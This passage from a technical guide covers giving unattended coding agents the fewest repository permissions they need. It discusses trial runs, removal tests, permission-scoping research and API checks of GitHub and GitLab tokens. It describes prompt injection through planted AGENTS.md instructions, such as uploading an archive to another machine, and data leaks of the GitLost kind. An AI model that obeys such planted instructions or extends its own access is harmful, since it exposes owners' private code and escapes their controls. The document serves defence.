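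The trial token has to be fairly broad, because a refused request may end the run before the agent attempts the later operations. It is therefore sensible to run the trial on a copy of the repository, with a person watching. That person should also read the recommended list of permissions before adopting it, because a monitor records what the agent did, whether or not the task required it. If the agent looked through an unrelated repository or followed an instruction planted in a file, the list will include the permissions for that too.

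Rarely used operations are harder to deal with, because they may not occur during the trial at all. The linter might find a warning in a workflow file only once a month, and changing that file requires a separate permission. Or a colleague might add a private library from another repository, which the agent must then read to run the tests. Suppose the agent needs some operation on a fraction p of nights and that the nights are independent. The chance that n trial runs all miss it is

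(1 − p)ⁿ

If a task needs an operation on 5% of nights, ten trial runs have about a 60% chance of missing it. The team would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Most teams won't watch an agent for 59 nights, but they can add cases that trigger rare operations to the copied repository, such as a workflow file with a linter warning. When a rare operation turns up, the owner doesn't have to allow it. The linter agent could leave workflow files alone and mention the warning in its pull request, which is probably better than giving it permission to change them every night.

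### Removing permissions one at a time

A trial shows which permissions the agent used, but the agent might have managed without some of them. To find out, the team can remove a permission and run the task again.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) automated this kind of test for a different purpose, detecting malicious instruction files. Many coding agents read files such as AGENTS.md, which explain a project's conventions, and an attacker who can edit such a file can tell the agent to do something beyond its task. If the agent can finish its task without the access that an instruction in the file requires, that instruction is suspicious.

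In the running example, a developer asks the agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The project's instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to another machine first. A language model translates the upload instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other machine.

Aletheia then runs the task in a sandbox with all the requested permissions, and once more for each permission with only that one removed. With n permissions this takes n + 1 runs. Each run starts from the same copy of the project, and the agent always sees the full instruction file. Functional tests, which check whether the software behaves correctly, decide whether a run succeeded. The rule for a permission p is:

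Unnecessary(p) ⇔ Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C)

Y is the finished work from the full run, and Y₋ₚ is the finished work from the run without p. Both must pass the tests. A(C) is everything the full sandbox allows, and A(C₋ₚ) is everything the restricted sandbox allows. The last condition requires the restricted sandbox to allow strictly less, because permissions can overlap. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, so a successful run doesn't show that the agent can do the task with less access.

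Aletheia flagged all 314 instruction files in the test that contained attacks. It also flagged three of the 85 harmless files (3.5%). Eighty of the harmless files came from real projects, and the researchers had verified them by hand. The other five came from the same collection as the attacks. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

These results are good, but the task was easy. The researchers used the renaming job and a single model, GPT-5.5, for every file. Renaming a function requires so little access that almost any upload or attempt to read a password is unnecessary. Aletheia controlled access to files, programs and network connections, but did not test token permissions.

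The same procedure should work for tokens, though, since a program can request an installation token before each run and leave out one permission. The tests have to cover the whole task. If they checked only the linter agent's fixes, a run without write access to pull requests would pass even though the agent couldn't open the pull request.

A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one. The agent may have chosen a poor plan or run out of time for reasons unrelated to the missing permission, so the team should repeat the run before concluding that the permission is necessary. Restrictions can also disrupt agents. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that success fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. In *Permission Denied*, each run starts only after a check confirms that every restriction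 is active. A removal test needs the same check, because otherwise a run may succeed only because the agent still had the permission.

Two permissions may each be unnecessary on their own, yet removing both can make a task fail. Suppose an agent only reads comments, and its token grants read access to both issues and pull requests. If the endpoint accepts either permission, the agent still succeeds when one is removed but fails if both are removed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and claim only to find permissions that are individually unnecessary.

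A team that wants a usable list can test permissions one at a time, permanently removing each unnecessary one before testing the next. This still takes n + 1 runs. If the agent behaves consistently, none of the permissions left at the end can be removed, although testing in a different order might have produced a shorter list.

### Can a model choose the permissions?

Asking a model what the task needs would take less work. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026), Yan, Weng and colleagues tested whether models can answer. They gave each model a task and a terminal environment and asked it to write a policy stating which files the agent could read, change or run. For each of the 120 tasks in their benchmark, AuthBench, people reviewed the correct permissions, and programs check whether the task succeeds under the model's policy and whether an attack does.

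Frontier models often wrote policies that left out access the task required and also granted access it didn't need, including to sensitive files. Telling a model to be more cautious won't solve the problem, since it would probably then leave out even more of what the task requires. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each one became more consistent in its own kind of error, granting either too much or too little.

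Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first worked through the task without carrying it out and listed everything it might need. It then checked whether the task required each entry and whether the entry was sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested. AuthBench covers files rather than repository tokens, but the same two steps seem sensible for choosing a token's permissions.

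Another option is to have a separate model decide, so that the agent doesn't choose its own permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this using 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. The descriptions come from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, and each is labeled with which of 15 permissions the task requires. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of them and kept the other 100 for testing. For comparison, Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model given six examples and no training, and a simple method based on word counts.

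| Method | Tasks given too much | Tasks given too little | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks required, calculated for each permission and then averaged. Before the experiments, Noyan required a precision of at least 0.90 for real use, with fewer than 10% of tasks given too few permissions. No setting of any model met both conditions. The strictest setting of RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941 but gave 27% of tasks too few permissions.

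Noyan also reports that the full system removed 84.4% of the risk an agent would carry with all 15 permissions, with riskier permissions counting for more. Limits based on department alone removed 27.9%. This difference supports choosing permissions for each task instead of for each job title. But the measure also gives credit for removing permissions a task needed. For an unattended agent, a 21% error rate would mean that about one run in five lacked something it required. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by such false denials and by the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

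Some of the errors came from permissions that were too broad. A single permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the cases in which RoBERTa-large granted too much at its recommended setting. Noyan argues that no model can fix this, because the permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. GitHub's write access to contents has the same defect, because it can't be limited to new branches.

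Noyan warns that a model that reads the task description will grant too many permissions if an attacker has altered the text. The risk is small for the linter agent, whose owner writes the description once, but serious for an agent that takes its task from a public issue, because a stranger then writes the text that determines the agent's permissions.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, took a different approach in August. They trained the agent to use less authority, whatever its credentials allowed. Their system scores each action from 0 to 1 on six counts: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. For a whole run it keeps the highest score on each count, z, and compares it with the score that the task justifies, z_req:

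Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

Only the excess Δ lowers the agent's reward, so the agent isn't penalized for using authority that the task justifies. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of attempts in which it completed the task without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The higher figure comes from the best of three training runs. In a smaller test, the model from that run scored 97.63%, while the other two scored about 86%.

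The improvement carried over poorly to ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark that tests whether an agent switches to a more powerful tool after an ordinary one fails temporarily. The untrained model used more privilege than necessary in 45.2% of cases and the trained one in 45.0%. After 400 further training tasks, half of them styled after the benchmark, the rate fell to 38.05%. The model seems to have learned to avoid excess privilege mainly in the kinds of situation it had practised. That is a concern for unattended runs, where temporary failures are common and nobody is there to tell the agent to wait.

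Tu and Tu say that such training complements permission checks and sandboxes rather than replaces them. The training also doesn't determine which permissions a task needs, because someone still has to decide how much authority each task justifies. But it could make a trial run more useful, since a restrained agent would make fewer unnecessary requests for the monitor to record.

### Permissions that change during the run

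All these methods produce one list of permissions for the whole run, but an agent's plan can change during the run. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that summarises the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. The user then asks it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the next request may concern another repository. A single list that covers all three jobs grants more permissions than any one of them needs.

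The same thing happens within a single task. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), an agent changes a timeout setting in one file and then has to make a matching change in a second. It needs the second file only for that step, but a fixed list gives it access for the whole task. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access when the step begins and withdraws it when the step ends. The agent can request only access that someone declared beforehand, so it can't get into an unrelated file by arguing that the file looks useful.

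Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more general version, elastic least privilege, in October 2026. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more from a wider set, called an envelope, that its owner has approved in advance. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use when it plans, so it has a reason to choose a way of doing the job that uses less and to give permissions back early. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the limits even if the agent ignores the budget.

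The cost depends partly on how powerful the permission is. The authors suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as the lethal trifecta, with the power to change things counted alongside a way to send information out. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has, the multiplier is

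s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. A property still counts after the agent gives back the permission that introduced it, because the agent may remember what it read. Under this rule, the agent in the GitLost case could not have combined all three in one session.

This answers the objection in principle, but the paper is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves open how best to build such a system and how well it would work. A language model might ignore the prices, and an administrator sets them by judgement rather than by measuring risk.

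An unattended agent also can't ask its owner for permissions outside the envelope, at least not until morning. The team therefore has to use the methods above to work out in advance every permission the task might need, including those for rare operations, and put them all in the envelope. Only the length of time the agent holds each permission changes.

For the linter agent, a fixed list of two permissions on one repository is probably good enough. A team that uses a GitHub App can still get some of the benefit with little effort by having a program outside the agent's control request a read-only token while the agent studies the code, and one with write access only when the fixes are ready. An instruction hidden in the code then couldn't make the agent push anything while it was still reading, although it could still influence what the agent pushes at the end.

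## How can a program find out what a credential allows?

Before the run, a team has to find out what the agent's credential allows and compare that with what the task needs. On GitLab, a program can use a personal access token to request that token's details. GitHub lists a classic token's scopes in its API responses, but it does not do the same for fine-grained and installation tokens, which makes them harder to inspect even though they suit an unattended agent best.

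A program can at least tell GitHub's token types apart by their prefixes. According to GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering*, which documents a feature of the GitHub MCP server, classic tokens start with `ghp_`, fine-grained tokens with `github_pat_` and installation tokens with `ghs_`. The program should check the prefix first, since each type needs a different request.

### Classic tokens on GitHub

GitHub lists a classic token's scopes in the header `X-OAuth-Scopes`. To get it, a program can send `HEAD /user` with the token. A `HEAD` request asks for the headers alone, without the data that a `GET` request would return. The line that matters looks like this:

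`x-oauth-scopes: delete_repo, gist, read:org, repo`

The linter agent needs only `repo` from this list. The most dangerous of the others is `delete_repo`, which would let the agent delete any of the six repositories the token's owner administers.

GitHub also returns a similarly named header, `X-Accepted-OAuth-Scopes`. It lists the scopes that the requested operation checks for, so a program that reads it by mistake gets information about the operation instead of the token.

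Comparing scope names as plain text gives wrong answers because some scopes include others. For example, `repo` includes `public_repo`, and `admin:org` includes `write:org`, which includes `read:org`. GitHub removes the redundant names when it saves a token. If an application requests `user`, `gist` and `user:email`, the token's list contains only `user` and `gist`. A program looking for `user:email` would report it as missing even though the token has that access. The program therefore has to expand each scope into everything it includes, and it should also do this when checking for excess permissions, since a token with `admin:org` passes a test for `read:org`.

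Users can change a classic token's scopes after creating it, so a list saved at creation may be out of date. The program should read the header shortly before every run.

The header doesn't list repositories. A classic token with `repo` covers every repository its owner can access, and a program can list them with `GET /user/repos`. GitHub returns this list in pages of 30 entries by default. The owner in the linter example can write to 40 repositories, so a program that stopped after the first page would miss at least ten of them.

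### Fine-grained tokens on GitHub

GitHub does not send the `X-OAuth-Scopes` header in response to requests made with a fine-grained token. Review Board, a code review tool, had relied on that header to check whether a token was adequate, and its developers ran into the problem when they added support for fine-grained tokens. The program now requests something that requires the necessary permissions and checks whether GitHub refuses.

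This catches a token with too little access before anyone depends on it. But a successful request shows only that the token has enough access for that request. A token with administration rights on every repository in the organisation would produce the same result. While making the change, the developers also noticed that they had been asking users for excessive scopes on classic tokens, such as `admin:repo_hook`, even though `repo` already covers webhooks.

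An organisation can get the full list of permissions. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for personal access tokens* describes the request:

`GET /orgs/{org}/personal-access-tokens`

The reply covers the approved fine-grained tokens that can access the organisation's resources. Each entry includes the token's name, owner, expiry date and last use, together with its permissions in this form:

`"permissions": {"organization": {"members": "read"}, "repository": {"metadata": "read"}}`

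For the linter agent, the program should find `contents` and `pull_requests` set to `write`. GitHub also adds `metadata` at `read` automatically, so a strict comparison shouldn't report that as excess. The field `repository_selection` shows whether the token covers all the organisation's repositories. If it doesn't, the program can list the repositories the token covers by adding the entry's ID and `/repositories` to the address.

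Only a GitHub App with the organisation permission "Personal access tokens" at the read level can send these requests, so the agent's own token won't work. The agent shouldn't get the app's credential either, because the app can see the details of other members' tokens and, with write access, could revoke them. It is safer to run the query in a separate program that passes only the result to the pre-launch check.

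The program must also know which entry to look for. An entry doesn't contain the token itself, so someone has to record the token's name or ID when creating the token. GitHub gives each entry two numbers, `id` and `token_id`, and its example uses `id` in the URL for listing repositories. A program that confuses the two may look up the wrong token or none at all.

A developer who works alone has no organisation to ask, but can write down the token's permissions when creating it and update the record whenever they change. The developer may forget to do this, so the program should still test a few operations before each run.

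### Expiry dates

A program that uses a personal access token with an expiry date can read that date without special access. According to GitHub's *Expiration options for personal access tokens* (2021), GitHub returns it in the `GitHub-Authentication-Token-Expiration` header. The program should compare the date with the run's likely end time.

The meaning of a missing header depends on the type of token. Ayesh (2023) changed Composer, a package installer for the programming language PHP, so that it reports that a token "does not expire" when the header is missing. This is reasonable for a personal access token, but GitHub announced the header only for that type, so a program shouldn't assume the same of an installation token, which lasts an hour.

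If an organisation uses SAML, a common standard for single sign-on, its administrators can also send `GET /orgs/{org}/credential-authorizations` to get the expiry dates of all personal access tokens authorised for the organisation (GitHub, *Expiration dates of SAML-authorized PATs available via API*, 2021). The list can also show that a token lacks this authorisation.

### Installation tokens on GitHub

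With an installation token, the best time to find out the permissions is when GitHub issues it. A program requests the token like this:

`POST /app/installations/{installation_id}/access_tokens`

GitHub gives an example in which a program asks for one repository, write access to issues and read access to contents. The reply contains the token, its expiry time and these fields:

`"permissions": {"issues": "write", "contents": "read"}, "repository_selection": "selected"`

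The program should save this part of the reply for the pre-launch check, because the token doesn't produce an `X-OAuth-Scopes` header later.

The reply may also contain a field named `repositories`. According to an older copy of the documentation for Octokit, GitHub's library for using its API, GitHub leaves this field out if the request named no repositories. The token then covers every repository in the installation. A program could wrongly treat the missing field as an empty list, find no unwanted repositories and approve the broadest token the app can get.

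The program can send `GET /installation/repositories` with the new token to list the repositories the token can access. For the linter agent, the list should contain exactly one repository. This request also works if another program obtained the token and didn't save the reply, but it doesn't show the token's permissions.

In GitHub Actions, a job usually receives its token without the team requesting one. The log of each job's set-up step lists the permissions GitHub gave `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so a person can compare them with the workflow file after a trial run.

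### GitLab

GitLab makes the check much simpler. GitLab's *Personal access tokens API* gives the request, which a program sends with the token it wants to check:

`GET /personal_access_tokens/self`

The reply includes the token's scopes, its expiry date and whether it is active. GitLab's proposal for this request, *Add API endpoint to view details of the provided token*, explains that a token with too little access could make a migration of projects between servers fail midway. Checking the scopes first would prevent such a migration from starting, and the same reason for checking applies to unattended agents.

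For a fine-grained token, the permissions are in a separate field, `granular_scopes`. One entry in GitLab's example reads:

`{"access": "selected_memberships", "permissions": ["read_job"], "project_id": 6, "group_id": null}`

This entry allows the token to read jobs in project 6. Both ID fields are null if `access` is `all_memberships`, which covers every project and group the user belongs to. The program should therefore read `access` first, because treating a null `project_id` as "no project" would classify some of the broadest tokens as the narrowest. GitLab's example also shows the broad scope `api` in the same token's ordinary `scopes` field. If real replies look like this, a program that reads only `scopes` will report far more access than the token has.

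A second request, `GET /personal_access_tokens/self/associations`, lists the groups and projects the token can access, 20 to a page. Adding `min_access_level=30` limits the list to those where the token has at least the Developer role. The request is useful for an older token, whose scopes don't name any projects. GitLab says the list generally includes everything the user is a member of, so `granular_scopes` is probably the better guide for a fine-grained token.

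GitLab moved fine-grained tokens from beta to general availability in version 19.2, according to an announcement it updated in August 2026. They work with all of GitLab's REST API, its main interface for programs, and a growing part of its GraphQL API. On a server that an organisation runs itself, their status depends on the installed version. For example, one such server's copy of the GitLab help page *Fine-grained permissions for personal access tokens* marks them as beta.

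A token's scopes don't show whether a group accepts the token. GitLab's *Fine-grained personal access tokens* explains that the owner of a top-level group on GitLab.com can require fine-grained tokens from a chosen date. After that date, older tokens stay in users' lists but can't access the group's projects. A program could therefore see the scope `api` on a token that fails at the first request. The error message includes the permission that a fine-grained token would need. On self-managed servers, by contrast, existing older tokens work until they expire.

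A GitLab token can expire during an overnight run because it stops working at midnight UTC, at the start of its expiry date. If a run starts at 10 p.m. UTC on March 4 with a token that expires on March 5, the agent has two hours, but a program that compares only the dates would calculate that it has a day.

A token's expiry date doesn't always limit how long an agent has access. GitLab allows some tokens to rotate themselves, meaning a program can use the token to revoke it and get a new one that expires later. An agent with such a token could extend its own access, so the check should find out whether the token can rotate itself.

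### Other platforms

Bitbucket, like GitHub, returns a token's scopes in the `X-OAuth-Scopes` header. If a request fails because a scope is missing, the error message lists the scopes the token has and those the operation requires.

Azure DevOps, Microsoft's software development platform, can list a user's personal access tokens with their scopes and expiry dates. The request needs a token from Microsoft Entra, the company's sign-in service, so a program can't make it with the personal access token it is checking.

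Forgejo and Gitea are closely related platforms that organisations can run on their own servers. They also list a user's tokens and scopes, but the program has to send the user's username and password. That password would give an agent far more access than most tokens, so a separate program should make the request. If a token lacks a required scope, the error message names it.

These interfaces can differ between versions, and a team should try the requests with a test token before relying on them.

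| Credential | Request | What to read | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic token | `HEAD /user` | `X-OAuth-Scopes` | Covers every repository its owner can access |
| GitHub fine-grained token | `GET /orgs/{org}/personal-access-tokens` | `permissions`, `repository_selection`, `token_expires_at` | Only a GitHub App can send the request |
| GitHub installation token | `POST /app/installations/{installation_id}/access_tokens` | `permissions`, `repositories`, `expires_at` | The program has to save the reply |
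| GitLab personal access token | `GET /personal_access_tokens/self` | `scopes` or `granular_scopes`, `expires_at` | The group may not accept older tokens |
| Bitbucket access token | Any API request | `X-OAuth-Scopes` | Scopes don't include branch rules |
| Azure DevOps personal access token | `GET /{organization}/_apis/tokens/pats` | `scope`, `validTo` | Needs a Microsoft Entra token |
| Forgejo or Gitea access token | `GET /api/v1/users/{username}/tokens` | `scopes` | Needs the user's password |

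### What a refusal means

If a program can't read a token's permissions, it has to try some operations and interpret the refusals. GitHub's status code helps with this but isn't enough on its own.

A 401 response means that GitHub does not accept the credential itself. For example, an expired installation token produces a 401, and the program has to request a new token.

A 403 reply often means that the token lacks a permission. For a fine-grained token, the error message then reads "Resource not accessible by personal access token", and for a GitHub App it ends in "by integration". The `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions` header shows which permissions the request needed. A 403 can also result from organisation policy or from sending too many requests, for which GitHub returns either 403 or 429. If the program has sent too many requests, `x-ratelimit-remaining` is 0 or the error message mentions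 a secondary limit. The program should then wait before trying again, since GitHub may ban an integration that keeps sending requests. If it reports a missing permission instead, the owner may needlessly replace the token with a broader one.

GitHub returns a 404 (not found) when a program requests a private repository that its token can't access, because a 403 (forbidden) would confirm to someone without access that the repository exists. A program therefore can't tell from the code whether the linter agent's token doesn't cover the target or someone has renamed the repository.

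Several other mistakes produce a 404. The fine-grained token may belong to the wrong owner, such as the developer's account instead of the organisation. The token's owner may lack the necessary role. The address may have an extra slash at the end, or the program may have sent a type of request that the endpoint doesn't support.

To narrow down the cause of a 404 response, a person or a separate program can repeat the exact request with a credential that is known to work. If the repeated request succeeds, the address is right and the agent's token is the problem. The same comparison also helps the team confirm that the agent can't access a repository. If the repository's name were misspelled, GitHub would return 404 whatever the token allowed, and the team would wrongly conclude that the restriction was working.

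### Replies that are easy to misread

An empty list of scopes doesn't mean that a token has no access. The documentation in pkg.go.dev's *scopes* (2026) describes a function, written for the GitHub MCP server, that reads the `X-OAuth-Scopes` header and returns a list of scopes. The list is empty for a classic token without scopes, but also for any fine-grained token, because GitHub doesn't send the header for fine-grained tokens. A fine-grained token that can delete every repository in an organisation therefore gives the same result as a classic token that can only read public information.

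A classic token with an empty scope list might also be able to push code, because GitHub's documentation for the MCP server says that the header listing the scopes leaves out `public_repo`, which allows changes to public repositories. A program should record an absent header as "unknown" and, if the header is empty, test what the token can do before treating it as harmless.

GitHub's description of a repository contains a field that looks like a direct answer:

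`"permissions": {"admin": false, "push": false, "pull": true}`

For a personal token, this field probably shows the role of the token's owner. The clearest evidence concerns `viewerPermission`, a similar field in GitHub's GraphQL API. jedwards1211 (2024) tried it with several kinds of token, then found that GitHub's documentation defines it as the user's permission level, and concluded that it couldn't show what the token itself allows. If the REST field works the same way, it would show `"push": true` for a read-only fine-grained token whenever the token's owner can push.

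For an installation token, the field can instead understate access. semantic-release, a tool that automates software releases, used to rely on `push` to check whether it could publish. According to comments in its code, `push` is always false for a GitHub App installation, and the whole field is missing with the token from GitHub Actions. It now skips the check in Actions. For other installations, it confirms only that the credential is an installation token, because the developers found no way to check that it has all the required permissions.

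The role is still worth knowing because it limits what a personal token can do. Tanna, in *What level of access do I have on that GitHub repository?*, describes a request for a named user's role: `GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/collaborators/{username}/permission`. It works only for callers with push access to the repository, and others get a 403. It also doesn't work for a GitHub App, which has no user role to report.

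Anyone can read a public repository, so a successful request for a public file doesn't show that the agent's token covers that repository, or even that the token has any permissions. A test of read access has to request something private.

Listing the repositories a token can reach can also mislead a program, because the list may include public repositories the token wasn't created for. In *GitHub's Fine-Grained PATs Hide Your Private Repos*, shekodn found that `GET /user/repos` with a fine-grained token returned more than 100 public repositories before the private ones the token was for. A program that counted all of them as granted would greatly overstate the token's access. If it read only the first page, it might wrongly conclude that the token didn't cover the target repository. Requesting that repository by name is a better check.

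However, a token may sometimes allow more than its stated permissions. In the discussion *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a user reported that such a token could create issues in public repositories, and according to a reply, a second test gave the same result. This is plausible because almost any GitHub user can open an issue in a public repository, but the evidence is users' reports, and GitHub may change the behaviour. It matters for leaks like GitLost because an agent whose token can read private code but seems unable to write anything might still be able to publish that code in an issue.

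### The start-up check in GitHub's MCP server

The GitHub MCP server, which gives a model tools for operations such as creating an issue, checks the agent's token at startup. If the token is classic, the server sends a `HEAD` request, reads the token's scopes and hides the tools that require scopes it lacks. If the token has only `repo` and `gist`, for example, the model doesn't see tools that require `admin:org` or `notifications`. Tools that only read repositories stay visible because they work on public repositories without any scope.

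The server skips this check for fine-grained and installation tokens. It shows the model all the tools, and GitHub refuses the operations the token doesn't allow. The remote version, which GitHub runs, also supports OAuth, which lets a user approve access in a browser. If a tool then needs a scope the user hasn't granted, the server prompts the user to approve it, which nobody can do during an unattended run.

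If the check fails, for instance because of a network problem, the server logs a warning and continues with all the tools visible. This is reasonable for someone using the server interactively, who would rather have a few useless tools than none. A team that copied this behavior for a pre-launch check would start the agent without knowing what the token allowed.

The server might also use results from an earlier token. In the discussion *Token-bound PAT scope caching to prevent stale tool filtering decisions*, a user reported that this could happen after someone replaced a token, and proposed a fix. A reply, apparently from the server's developers, denied it and said that the local server checks once at start-up and the HTTP version checks every request. The discussion doesn't settle whether the reported fault existed, but the result of a single check at start-up can become outdated. If the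 owner adds `delete_repo` during a run, the token gains that permission but the list of tools stays the same. GitHub tells users to restart the server after changing a token's scopes.

A pre-launch program can have the same problem if it saves its results. If it stores them under the token's name, it may apply old results to a replacement token with the same name. Even the same token may have different scopes by the next night. Repeating the check before every run is simplest, since one `HEAD` request takes very little time.

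A token keeps the same permissions when the server hides tools from the agent. GitHub presents this filter as a way to reduce clutter and prevent errors, and the server's code applies it only to the list of tools. Calls to the hidden tools would have failed with that token anyway, so the agent loses no authority. If the owner replaces the token with a broader one and restarts the server, the server lists more tools for the model.

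A team can also hide tools that the token does allow, which may prevent some mistakes. But many coding agents can run commands too. If the linter agent can read the token from a settings file or its environment, it can send a request straight to GitHub. GitHub checks the token, not the list of tools, so a token with `delete_repo` would still let the agent delete a repository even if the server offered no tool for that.

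## How can write access be tested without harming the repository?

GitHub may refuse a write that a token's permissions allow, because of the owner's role, organisation policy or a branch rule. Suppose the linter agent's token has write access to contents, and the organisation adds a rule that every new branch name must start with a ticket number. The agent's push fails at the end of the night, although the token's permissions haven't changed. For some tokens, a program can't retrieve the list of permissions.

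A write probe is a request sent before launch to check whether a credential can write, designed to leave little or no trace. Less intrusive probes give less certain answers, so a team has to decide how much disturbance to accept for more certainty. The probes below start with the least intrusive. Security tools use several of them to find out what a token allows, and owners can run the same ones on their own tokens.

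### A read request that requires push access

The least invasive test is Tanna's, which looks up a collaborator's role without writing anything. The lookup succeeds only if the caller can push to the repository. *GitHub Fine-Grained Personal Access Tokens*, from the documentation for the security-testing tool Gato-X, describes using the collaborators endpoint to check for write access to public repositories.

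This leaves nothing behind, but it probably tests only the role of the token's owner, so a read-only token could pass.

### What a dry-run push checks

Git can simulate a push:

`git push --dry-run origin HEAD:refs/heads/preflight-test`

Git's manual describes the option as "Do everything except actually send the updates." A reader might conclude that the server checks the push and then discards it. To see why that is wrong, it helps to know what a real push over HTTPS involves:

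1. Git asks the server for its current branches and tags. It adds `service=git-receive-pack` to the request, which shows that it intends to push.
2. Git compares the reply with the local branches and works out what to send.
3. Git sends the name of each branch to change, the old and new commits, and any data the server lacks.
4. The server checks the changes, accepts or refuses them, and reports the result for each branch.

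A dry run stops after step 2. The server can reject the credential at step 1, since Git's rules for HTTP transfers require a 403 if the repository exists but the client may not access it. A successful dry run can therefore show that the token may push to the repository, but not that it may push to a particular branch, because Git never sends the server the name of the branch it would have changed. Git's *send pack*, the source code for this part of a push, shows that a dry run marks each branch as successful without sending the update request to the server.

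In the linter example, a dry run to the protected main branch would report success, although GitHub would refuse the real push.

Bailey (2012) reports this problem in *gerrit doesn't check permissions for git push --dry-run*. Bailey was writing a script, much like a pre-launch check, that developers would run to confirm that their projects had the right permissions in Gerrit, a code review server. But a dry run to the main branch succeeded for any registered user who could send changes to the project. Bailey thought the server had to be checking something, because a dry run failed if the push would have overwritten newer commits. Shawn Pearce, who had worked on the code, replied that Git makes that comparison on the user's own machine.

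A dry run can fail for reasons unrelated to the token, such as an out-of-date local branch or a pre-push hook (a script on the user's machine that can block a push).

Some servers also let anyone complete step 1 and check permissions only when the data arrives. A team should therefore try the dry run once with a token it knows is read-only. If it succeeds, the test can't show whether a token has write access on that server.

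### Deliberately invalid requests

GitHub's API has no dry-run option for opening a pull request, but a program can send a request that GitHub can't carry out. For example, `POST /repos/{owner}/{repo}/pulls` with an empty JSON object (`{}`) as the body can't open a pull request because it specifies no title or branch.

GitHub's response to a request with missing required fields suggests whether the token has write access to pull requests. If the token lacks that access, GitHub should return 403. If it has access, the request should pass the permission check and return 422 because of the missing fields.

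GitHub documents what the two codes mean but not which check comes first. If an endpoint checked the fields before the permissions, it would return 422 to everyone. A team can find out the order by sending the same request with two tokens, one with the permission and one without.

| Reply without the permission | Reply with the permission | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 403 | 422 | The probe can tell the tokens apart |
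| 404 | 422 | It can, but a wrong address would also give 404 |
| 422 | 422 | It can't, as GitHub probably checks the fields first |
| 403 | 403 | Something else is blocking both, such as organisation policy or a rate limit |

The request also has to be well-formed JSON, because GitHub returns 400 for malformed JSON, and that response gives no information about permissions. Leaving out a required field is a safer way to make the request invalid than naming a branch that doesn't exist, because the request would become valid if somebody created that branch. When a request fails validation, GitHub's reply includes an error code, such as `missing_field`, so the program can confirm that the request failed for the intended reason.

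GitGuardian's *GitHub Fine Grained Personal Access Token* lists about 80 requests that the company's analyser sends to find out what a token can do. They include requests to open a pull request, publish a release, add a webhook and register an SSH key on the user's account. According to GitGuardian, they "are designed to capture metadata and not to function effectively".

The list gives addresses but not the contents of the requests, so nobody should copy it without working out what will make each request fail. For example, `PUT /user/blocks/*` blocks the user whose name replaces the asterisk. It has no title or other field to leave out, so a probe with a real username could block a colleague.

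If an invalid request fails as planned, it leaves nothing in the repository. But a 422 response doesn't prove that a valid request would succeed, because GitHub rejects the invalid one before applying branch-specific rules. On a public repository, a 422 is even weaker evidence, since almost any GitHub user can propose a change there.

### Updates that change nothing

A program can also test write access by sending a valid update that changes nothing. Gato-X does this for issues and pull requests by sending an existing one a `PATCH` request, normally used for edits, with no changes in it. A 200 response is better evidence of write access than a 422 from an invalid request, because GitHub accepted the update instead of stopping at an error.

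The probe should update an existing issue or pull request that someone other than the token's owner opened. People can edit issues they opened themselves even if they can't edit anyone else's, so a successful update to one of the owner's own issues may not show that the token can edit others.

The probe should also leave the fields out of its write request. If it reads the title and sends the same title back, it will undo any change a colleague makes to the title between the two requests.

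Gato-X's test for write access to GitHub Actions carries a similar risk. It reads the settings that control how workflows identify themselves to outside services, then writes the same settings back. If an administrator changed them between the read and the write, the test could restore the old values and break a deployment. The linter agent doesn't need write access to Actions, so its owner has no reason to run this test every night.

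### Objects that no branch uses

None of these requests reliably shows that a token can write code. A program can test this by creating a blob, the object in which Git stores a file's contents. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Git blobs* lists the required permission as write access to contents, the same permission the linter agent needs to push.

An operator can test write access by sending `POST /repos/{owner}/{repo}/git/blobs` with short text as the content. GitHub returns 201 if it creates the blob. Since no commit refers to the blob, it doesn't appear on any branch, and people who clone the repository won't normally receive it.

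The blob stays in GitHub's storage, at least for a while. GitHub's API can create and read blobs but not delete them. Blobs won't accumulate if the program sends exactly the same text every night, because Git names each blob by a hash of its contents, so identical text always produces the same object. The text should contain nothing private, since the program can't delete it afterward.

Successfully creating a blob shows that the token has write access to the repository's contents and that no organisation policy blocks the request. It doesn't test branch rules, because a blob doesn't belong to a branch, so the rule about ticket numbers would still stop the agent's push.

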